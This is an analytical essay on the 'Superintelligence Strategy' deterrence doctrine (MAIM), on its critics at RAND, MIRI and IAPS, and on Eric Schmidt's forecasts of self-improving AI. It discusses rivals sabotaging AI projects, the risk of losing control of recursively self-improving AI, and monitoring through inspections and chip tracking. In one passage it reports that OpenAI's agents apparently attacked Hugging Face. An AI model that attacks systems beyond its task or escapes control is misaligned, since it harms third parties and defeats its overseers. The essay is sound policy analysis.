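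The second half depends on how a state would get to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that it would come from an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", meaning recursive self-improvement without humans directing the research. In the interview, Hendrycks supposed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers and replaced them with 100,000 AI copies of a world-class researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They would equal ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff, not counting the extra work done on nights and weekends. Progress would speed up by much less if the copies had to share the same chips for their experiments. But people could not check so much work without greatly slowing it down, and a government that believed it was in a race would be tempted not to check it.

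The dilemma omits a third case, in which the project fails or produces only a somewhat better model. An attack by the rival would then have been unnecessary, so the rival should consider how likely this case is before deciding whether to attack.

### From spying to bombing

The authors call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", and they list a state's options in order of escalation. A state starts with espionage. It watches the developer's buildings, reads internal messages and breaks into employees' phones to learn how dangerous the project is and where it is vulnerable. The authors think one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies. Great powers spy on each other constantly, so this step changes little between them.

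The next step is covert sabotage. Hackers might steal a model's weights, corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. An employee under threat might do the same from inside. The aim is a model that finishes training but performs disappointingly. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so engineers might blame a bug. The authors cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a malicious program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

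Covert sabotage may be effective at delaying a project, but its secrecy makes it a poor deterrent. A developer who thinks a failed run was bad luck will fix the supposed bug and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is responsible. But the victim, or at least the next country considering such a project, still has to know that sabotage is likely.

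If covert methods fail, a state can launch an open cyberattack that deletes the project's code or shuts down the data centre's cooling system or power plant. The next step up is a physical attack, such as a missile strike on the data centre or its power plant. At the top of the ladder, the conflict is no longer mainly about one project, and states attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

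The authors considered physical attacks "likely unnecessary". Hendrycks said on the podcast that disabling a power plant would be enough. Schmidt described the scenario more dramatically three months later, in a speech at an AI exhibition in Washington. According to Fortune (2025), he described a competitor about six months behind America that realises it may never catch up, and so has to consider bombing American data centres. Fortune traced the doctrine to *The Age of AI*, Schmidt's 2021 book with Kissinger and Huttenlocher, but the paper's authors wrote that they were introducing it.

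Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a dynamic, much as Cold War strategists described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. This denial is only partly convincing, because they also recommend that states improve their spying and their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects.

They were also unsure whether the standoff already existed. In the paper, they call it the "default regime" and say states must expect rivals to disable a bid for dominance. Two weeks after publication, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later and did not think China was yet considering the idea. His later description is easier to defend because, although countries could already sabotage each other's projects in 2025, deterrence also requires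 each government to believe that the other would do it.

### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several precautions against an accidental war over a data centre. Each power should tell the others what it would do at each step of the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that countries build large data centres far from cities. Military planners in the nuclear age placed missile silos away from cities for similar reasons. Attacking a power plant that serves only a data centre would put far fewer civilians at risk than attacking one that also supplies hospitals.

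"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that data centres should remain easy to attack. It estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a conventional one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to expand when the next model needed ten times as many chips, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Even a rumour of a bunker might convince rivals that its owner was preparing a bid for dominance, so the paper proposes agreements not to build them. These would follow the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which America and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

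Rivals also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. From outside, a data center used to train a superintelligence may look the same as one used to answer customers' questions. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections and compares them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. A company would not want foreign inspectors reading its code, so an AI system might examine the code on site instead and report only whether the company was keeping to the agreed limits, perhaps as a single yes or no. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, which is difficult to arrange between countries that suspect each other of planning sabotage.

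The paper suggests that states could eventually replace part of the threat of sabotage with joint off-switches, which would let several of them stop a project together. Of its proposals, this is the closest to the literal plug in Schmidt's interviews. Its authors hoped that the standoff would be temporary, and that it would give states time and reason to agree on a slow attempt at superintelligence under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a deal to share the benefits.

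### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks said in March that he used the acronym MAIM mostly to allude to MAD, and that the two differed in many ways. In September he and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and argued that the case for MAIM rested on features of AI itself. The table compares MAIM with MAD.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI deterrence (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What do states want to prevent? | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for dominance, or its loss of control over AI |
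| When would they act? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What would they damage? | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The project's code, chips or power supply |
| Do they need weapons that can survive a first strike? | Yes, or they could not retaliate | No, because they act first |
| Do people need to know who acted? | Yes, because the victim must know whom to punish | No, because the threat is to disable the project |
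| What has to stay vulnerable? | Each country's population | Each country's large data centres |
| How long should it last? | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify each other's projects |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. The nuclear attack that would trigger retaliation under MAD is hard to miss, but a president who relies on MAIM has to judge an unfinished project in another country, whose own engineers may not know whether it will work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments may misjudge such a project, but argue that the race to superintelligence creates this problem and that it would exist even without their proposal.

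Hendrycks and Khoja also object to critics who judge MAIM by whether it meets the usual conditions for MAD. This seems fair, since a plan to disable a project early does not need submarines that can survive a nuclear attack. But it also means that the decades in which MAD helped to prevent nuclear war give little reason to expect MAIM to work. They make a better comparison with America's effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which supports their claim that states can and do sabotage each other's projects. It is weaker evidence for deterrence, because Iran continued to enrich uranium after Stuxnet.

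A threat to wreck a data centre is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow, because the country making the threat risks much less by carrying it out. But it frightens the other side less, and a government that badly wants a superintelligence might accept the risk of losing some computers.

MAIM would exist alongside MAD and partly depend on it. A country whose data centre has just been blown up may want revenge, and fear of nuclear war is one of the few things that would limit its retaliation.

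### A small model of the decision to strike

The paper contains no formula for when a state would attack. The following model is the author's own, and all its numbers are invented. A rival strikes when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Here *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise prove decisive or escape control, *L* is the loss the rival would then suffer, and *C* is what the rival expects to lose by attacking, including from possible retaliation. The left side is the loss the rival can expect to avoid by attacking.

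Let *p* be 0.2, *L* be 1,000 and *C* be 60. If *s*, the chance that sabotage works, is 0.5, the rival expects to avoid a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100. This is more than 60, so it strikes. If *s* is 0.2, the rival expects to avoid a loss of only 40, so it does not strike. It is indifferent when *s* is 0.3.

Deterrence also requires the country building the system to change its mind. Suppose its project costs 80 and has a one in ten chance of producing a system that it controls and that gives it a decisive advantage worth 1,000. Without interference, its expected gain is 100, so it goes ahead. (This ignores what it would lose if the system escaped its control.) If it knows that a rival will strike with an even chance of success, the expected gain falls to 50, which is less than the project costs, so it stops. When *s* is 0.2, the rival will not strike, so the builder goes ahead.

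The model helps explain why the authors worry about bunkers. Suppose a bunker would reduce *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 but take four years to build. An attack would be worthwhile during those four years but not afterwards, and the rival knows this. The bunker would eventually protect the project, but building it would encourage the rival to strike early.

Inspections affect the rival's decision by changing *p*. If inspectors establish that a data centre only runs a chatbot, *p* might fall to 0.02. Even with an *s* of 0.5, attacking would then spare the rival an expected loss of only 10, much less than the attack's cost of 60.

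*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes remote data centres and precise cyberattacks, which make sabotage safer. If *C* falls from 60 to 15, the rival will strike even when sabotage works only one time in five, which makes its threat more credible. But the rival also needs less evidence to strike. With an *s* of 0.5, it previously had to see more than a 12 per cent chance that the project was dangerous, but now needs to see only more than 3 per cent. Safer sabotage therefore makes good inspections more important for preventing attacks on harmless projects.

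The decision depends heavily on the size of *L*. Suppose the rival's leaders believe a loss of control would kill everyone, and therefore set *L* at 1,000,000. With the original cost of 60 and an *s* of 0.5, they would strike if they saw a chance of about one in 8,000 that the project was dangerous. Almost any large AI laboratory might meet that threshold. Real leaders would also worry that an attack could start a nuclear war, which would make *C* far higher too. When a government thinks both acting and waiting could end in disaster, small changes in its estimates can change its decision, and outsiders can't predict it with much confidence.

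### Keeping AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments because they have data centres, cities and futures to lose, but a terrorist group may have none of these. The second part of the authors' strategy, nonproliferation, addresses misuse. Because threats are unlikely to change what terrorists want, it aims to limit what they are able to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat the specialised chips that train and run AI models like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its buyer, and buyers would have to report any resale. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would watch the chips between visits. In the paper's example, a company in Singapore buys chips legally and then secretly sends them to China, and inspectors would notice that the chips were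 missing.

Chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location by exchanging signals with computers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the two are at most 150 kilometres apart. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that this method could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then disable itself. Some of these features would need only new software.

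Controlling chips makes sense only if dangerous AI requires many of them. The authors report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its results on standard tests. This is good evidence that chips matter to anyone who wants the best model in a given year, but weaker evidence that they matter to terrorists, who need only a model good enough to help design a virus. Schmidt himself had predicted in 2023 that cheaper training would give many more people access to capable systems. The authors accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent defence, and want governments to use the extra time it provides to make society more resilient.

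"Superintelligence Strategy" also covers the security of model weights, since a group that steals a finished model does not have to train one. It recommends that companies keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, but treats keeping out China as much less important. Hendrycks said in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to stop a superpower would take many years and might require laboratories to dismiss their Chinese staff or demand security clearances. He also thought it would make the standoff less stable, because rivals who cannot see into a project will fear the worst. Leaving Chinese spies able to read OpenAI's messages is consistent with the rest of the strategy, but it will be hard to justify to American senators.

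The last layer protects publicly available models. Companies would check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology, screen questions and answers, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. They could also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity indicates that it is working on a weapon. A vaccine researcher with a verified employer could still get help that is unavailable to anonymous users.

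None of this works once a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Superintelligence Strategy accepts some publication, but recommends that companies first test each model and withhold any that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Two months earlier, according to Fortune, Schmidt had argued in the Washington Post that America should invest in open-source AI to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek. He can hold both views as long as the best open models are not yet dangerous. But if America wants its open models to match China's best, it will keep publishing more capable ones, and it may have to choose between keeping up with China and withholding a dangerous model.

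Hendrycks expected America and China to cooperate on this part of the strategy because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him, asked whether China might instead let a militant group acquire advanced AI to draw America into a war in the Middle East. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent because an AI system's abilities are so hard to separate that a sponsor could hardly provide the useful ones without also providing the ones it feared.

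### Competing in other ways

The third part, competitiveness, is about how a country can stay strong without racing to superintelligence. The authors recommend that America use AI in its weapons and military command, build more drones at home and, above all, make its own AI chips. Companies in America and allied countries account for more than 90 per cent of the value added in their supply chain, Hendrycks said, but the chain ends in Taiwan. He cited forecasters who saw at least a 20 per cent chance that China would invade the island during the decade. If it did, America could lose its main advantage over China in AI. China was spending roughly $50 billion a year on its own chip industry.

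Schmidt invests in military technology, so he has a financial interest in some of this advice. The advice about chips is still sensible, because the supply chain is fragile. But making plenty of chips at home may add to another danger, since a country can use the same chips to run its hospitals and factories on AI or to attempt a superintelligence. Hendrycks wanted to channel competition into robots, chips and drones, where being ahead is merely useful. His plan depends on rivals being able to tell that kind of competition from an attempt at superintelligence.

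*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that AI agents follow some familiar legal duties: to take reasonable care, to tell no outright lies and to be loyal to the people they serve, as a lawyer or financial adviser should be. The authors suggest these duties because they think it would be impractical to settle what is morally right before anyone uses agents. They also think governments would have to help people through rapid automation, since mass unemployment could destabilise a country without any foreign sabotage.

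### The strategies they reject

The authors present deterrence as an alternative to three other strategies. One is for governments to stay out of AI, which they reject because states already see AI as a route to military dominance and companies alone cannot prevent terrorists from misusing it. Another is a voluntary pause, which they reject because nobody would enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that rivals might accept a halt if they could detect cheating and stop it.

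They argue mainly against an American "Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build superintelligence before anyone else. A congressional commission had proposed something similar in November 2024, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Hendrycks did not think America could keep such a project secret. Satellites would photograph a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Many of those researchers come from rival countries and could not get a security clearance. By early 2025 he also thought China was too close behind for America to rely on staying ahead.

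The paper includes a diagram of how the project might end, starting with whether China sabotages it. If China does not, either country may get ahead, and either may lose control of its self-improving AI, in which case the authors expect everyone to die. If the leader keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes the other country. If America keeps control but fails to build one, China still treats the attempt as a severe provocation. Only one path gives America the dominance it wanted. The diagram is useful for listing the outcomes, but it does not assign them probabilities, so a supporter of the project could accept every branch and still believe that the favourable one is by far the most likely.

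### Governments do the stopping

In Schmidt's interviews, a company usually had to switch off its own system, and his conditions left open why it would want to. Under MAIM, the decision belongs to a government that would gain from stopping the project, which solves that problem. China's role in his argument also changed. In 2023 he had opposed a pause because it would benefit China, but now the prospect of Chinese sabotage was supposed to discourage America from going too far.

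A rival government may stop a project too soon, whereas the company running it may stop too late, because the government will not bear the loss if the project would have produced cheap energy or a cure for cancer. Inspections can correct honest mistakes about a project's purpose, but a rival may also have commercial reasons to call it dangerous.

Hendrycks assumed that the companies would develop AI as fast as they could, and thought that competition largely determined what their leaders did, whatever their personalities. He believed that people who wanted more safety should pressure governments rather than the companies. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that he was somewhat too pessimistic about companies.

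"Superintelligence Strategy" also sets an earlier trigger than Schmidt did at TED a month later, when his trigger was self-improvement that people could not control. Under MAIM, a state would act against a project because it was about to hand AI research over to machines, or had just done so, even though its engineers might still be fully able to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. Critics have since disputed this and much else in the proposal.

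Governments still need domestic rules under MAIM. A government that can order one of its own companies to stop has no reason to sabotage it, but it first has to know what the company is doing. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks imagined a president who learns of a big Chinese AI project from the CIA and asks how far along American companies are. Nobody in the room knows, because the government no longer requires the companies to report. He thought Chinese intelligence might well know more about them than the US government did.

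Hendrycks and Schmidt agreed on a strategy but may not have been equally confident. When asked whether he was sleeping better, Hendrycks said there was at least more of a strategy now. He put the chance of a catastrophe, or of AI ending extremely badly for everyone, at about 50 per cent, down from about 80 per cent some years earlier.

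## 2025 to 2026: objections to deterrence by sabotage, and replies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt at superintelligence. They also recommended that governments strengthen the resulting standoff, because they considered this the safest course available. Someone can accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the paper blurred the two claims. A reader who defended the paper in the comments under their article admitted that it "could have been clearer". Other early critics came from RAND, a research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hendrycks and Khoja answered all three groups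 that September.

### Seeing what a rival is building

A government must detect a dangerous project before it can stop it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies might watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

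Arnold worried that America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. America's spies might also miss a new model design, so that it did nothing until it was too late. Spying could also make the rivalry worse, because documents that show how far a laboratory has got may also show how to catch up with it. A country that catches a foreign spy can't tell whether the spy was trying to learn how far its laboratories had got or how to catch up with them.

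Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem. That is a good reason to prefer their plan to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to plans that don't ask governments to attack based on what their spies report.

David Abecassis raised another difficulty in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can hardly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. It could threaten other targets instead, which Abecassis compared to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with ordinary spying and lead to inspections later. This works only if ordinary spying is already good enough to support the first threats, which they have not shown.

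### Drawing the line

Abecassis doubted that MAIM would work because it does not meet several of the seven conditions he listed for successful deterrence. He did not object to threats as such. His essay begins with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries agree to stop advanced AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the agreement.

The first three conditions concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The next two concern the threat, which the state making it must be able and willing to carry out. The last two concern the threatened state. The threatened cost must outweigh what it hopes to gain, and its leaders must take costs and benefits into account.

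Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thought this was about the latest point at which anyone could react. Machines will probably take over the research a little at a time, so a state could keep advancing in "salami slices", none large enough to justify an attack. An earlier line would also be hard to draw. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. Even developers, who know more than a foreign government would, often can't predict a model's abilities before training, and they can add to those abilities afterwards by giving the model better tools.

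Schmidt's off-switch faced the same problem of gradual change.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". If talks fail to make a state's limits clear, they argue, early, limited sabotage can.

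These examples are less helpful than they look, because everyone notices a sudden blackout and a judge decides what was reasonable after the fact. A state relying on MAIM has to judge a gradual process before it is complete. Limited sabotage communicates something only if the victim recognises it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague red lines can deter, but they have not answered the worry about salami slices.

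Abecassis wanted to draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres, which other countries could monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits, since the same limits would hold back harmless systems.

### What an attack would leave standing

A sabotaged AI project may recover, unlike a target destroyed by nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr doubted that either America or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

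Cyberattacks have limits too. If hackers corrupt a training run, its developers can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the usual precedent, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He had also taken part in war games in which America and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he never saw them stop AI development. He admitted this was a small sample, and a war game mostly tests what its designers and players believe.

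Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are very vulnerable now. They cite the weaknesses of data centres and laboratory security, and point out that a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on research. The commenter who defended the paper added that stealing a model's weights can count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

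They also say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since it would slow a reckless project and make its riskiest methods less attractive. This is more modest than the original claim that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Delaying a project by a year might be very valuable if people used the time to make AI safer, but it would not mean that the project had been deterred.

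In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised perhaps the hardest objection in this group. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

The invented numbers in the earlier model of sabotage show when this reasoning works. In that model, an even chance of sabotage was enough to stop a project that cost 80 and might win a prize worth 1,000. If the prize is worth 2,000, the expected gain after allowing for sabotage is 100, which is more than the cost, so the country goes ahead. A large enough prize can therefore outweigh the threat of sabotage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the real prize as something close to control of the world.

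Abecassis concluded that states would have to threaten more than the project itself, which would make the standoff more dangerous. He conceded that cautious leaders might stop anyway, for fear of losing an enormous investment. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would keep going no matter what once it expected a strong response. They may be right, but their more modest claim about delay does not show that they are.

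### War, haste and secrecy

China might also be too frightened to carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cited the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite much the same American threat as proof that vague red lines work. If that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, and MAIM would then lose its most usable weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that China would risk far more to prevent its own subjugation than to cause a blackout.

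Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But America risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. On this view, the threat is least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and becomes believable only in an emergency.

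The RAND critics feared that the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold said this could happen because each government would expect its rival to attack if the rival believed a breakthrough was near, and so would have a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger too, and argue that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. In reply to the RAND critics, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they argued that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right, a war can begin between two countries that both believe they are defending themselves.

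The threat might also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. A country that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to stop them from attacking at all, as Mazarr noted, so countries have a reason to hurry. They also have a reason to hide their projects. Wildeford and Delaney sketched a strategy in which America would protect its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They called this risky, though not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

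Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that fortifies its project while refusing inspections gives its rivals "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That inference seems too quick. Under MAIM every country has been told to expect sabotage, so even a peaceful one has good reason to protect its data centres, and companies also need protection from ordinary criminals. Fortification is therefore weak evidence of aggression, and the objection about hiding still stands.

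### Certain destruction and uncertain malfunction

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own missiles will very probably survive and reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. They thought AI sabotage lacked some of these features and might lack the rest.

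*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula that shows why retaliation matters so much. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they are used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* can be read as the initial loss from acting. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000 (both numbers are invented). If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. As the chance approaches zero, the prize needed grows without limit, so a country with well-hidden missiles can safely wait.

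In this model, a country that loses the race to AGI has no such protection, because the winner dominates it completely and it cannot strike back, so waiting is dangerous. Mazarr similarly said that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

The formula partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since it makes sense for a country to act early if it will have no chance to respond later. But they answer the objection by giving up reliance on retaliation, which kept countries calm under nuclear deterrence, so MAIM would have to rely on inspections for that.

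### Whether states already behave this way

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and America's cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default for AI as well. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea is far weaker than America, so neither case is much evidence of what China would do to America in peacetime.

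Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody was yet seeing sabotage or threats aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither America nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of such sabotage or threats. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest, in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Covert sabotage may leave no public trace, so these observations don't prove that none has happened. But they do count against the claim that deterrence was already working, because a threat can only deter people who know about it.

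Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The forecast is reasonable, but in making it they concede that MAIM did not yet describe the world.

Delaney later put numbers on the prediction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

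The result is sensitive to small changes in these figures. If each were 80%, the result would be 51%, and if each were 50%, about 12%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to happen even when every step seems plausible.

His first step is disputed. Wildeford and Delaney argued that superintelligence might not lead to domination if China stayed only months behind, stole the best American models or kept its nuclear missiles safe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement without human direction could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats the paper as an example of hype about military AI.

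### Whether policy should build on it

Even a correct prediction would not settle what governments should do. Delaney thought that depended on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long delay may accept some risk of war to get one, unless they consider nuclear war the greater danger.

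Critics have proposed several alternatives to deterrence by sabotage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) want America to consider convincing its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They say Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence but do not consider whether a state could earn that trust. A state might try to earn it, for example, by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow.

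They acknowledge that a promise that requires a large sacrifice today may look trivial to a country that later becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that a later government may have different aims. If China were certain that America was about to gain such power and meant to use it, promises probably wouldn't reassure it. But China is likely to be unsure about both, so America need only reduce China's fear enough to make war unattractive. This is a good reply to the argument that no promise could be completely trustworthy.

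Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America disperse, conceal and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise almost the opposite, since they want large data centres to stay exposed.

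The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, with no moment when one country suddenly gains control. If he is right, nobody needs to attack, and well-protected data centres make everyone calmer. But if a laboratory could leap ahead within months, protecting and hiding data centres would make the leap harder to detect and stop.

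### The dialogue of September 2026, and Schmidt since publication

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

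An incident channel could help with false alarms. In July, OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the American government was responsible, and a quick message from Washington could have mattered a great deal. But with only an incident channel, neither side would know which projects the other would refuse to tolerate or have a way to inspect them.

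The dialogue also does not show that MAIM is working. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommended talks, but so did critics who reject threats of sabotage. Schmidt had been calling for talks since 2021, well before he proposed any such threat.

By June 2025, the critics at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had all published, but Schmidt had not abandoned the idea of deterrence by sabotage. He warned in a speech that month that a rival might bomb American data centres. The speech supported the prediction that rivals will act more than the hope that their threats will keep the peace. Schmidt did not co-write the September reply to the critics. At Harvard that December, he said that people had not agreed on how far was too far, which is very close to Abecassis's point about red lines.

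## 2025 to 2026: Schmidt's forecast of self-improving AI, tested

Deterrence by sabotage matters most if somebody might build a superintelligence soon. On 10 April 2025, the day before his TED interview, Schmidt told a summit in Washington how soon the AI industry expected one. His own think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), hosted the summit, and its *Episode 75* (2025) is the recording. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* gives the date of his talk.

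Schmidt expected that within a year AI programmers would replace "the vast majority of programmers" and AI would do mathematics as well as the best graduate students. AGI would follow in three to five years, between April 2028 and April 2030. By AGI he meant a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, a much higher standard than matching skilled workers. Within six years, by April 2031, he expected superintelligence, which he defined as computers "smarter than the sum of humans". These quotations come from the Special Competitive Studies Project's transcript of the talk, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* (2025). Schmidt called these beliefs the San Francisco consensus because, he said, everyone who held them lived there.

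He explained the reasoning more fully in March 2026 at the Abundance Summit, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript. Put together, the two talks give an argument with four steps:

1. Models get good at programming and mathematics first. A programmer can write a test for the right answer, so a model can practise for as long as it has electricity.
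2. AI companies use these models to write their own research software.
3. The models become able to do the research themselves. A company with 1,000 human researchers could then run perhaps a million artificial ones.
4. The artificial researchers build better models, which do better research, and progress gets steeper until it produces a superintelligence.

The third step is the hardest, because writing software is mostly what researchers do after they have decided what to try. For the fourth, Schmidt said that AI researchers know they have made progress when a model does better on their tests, but a model can do better on those tests without improving much at anything else.

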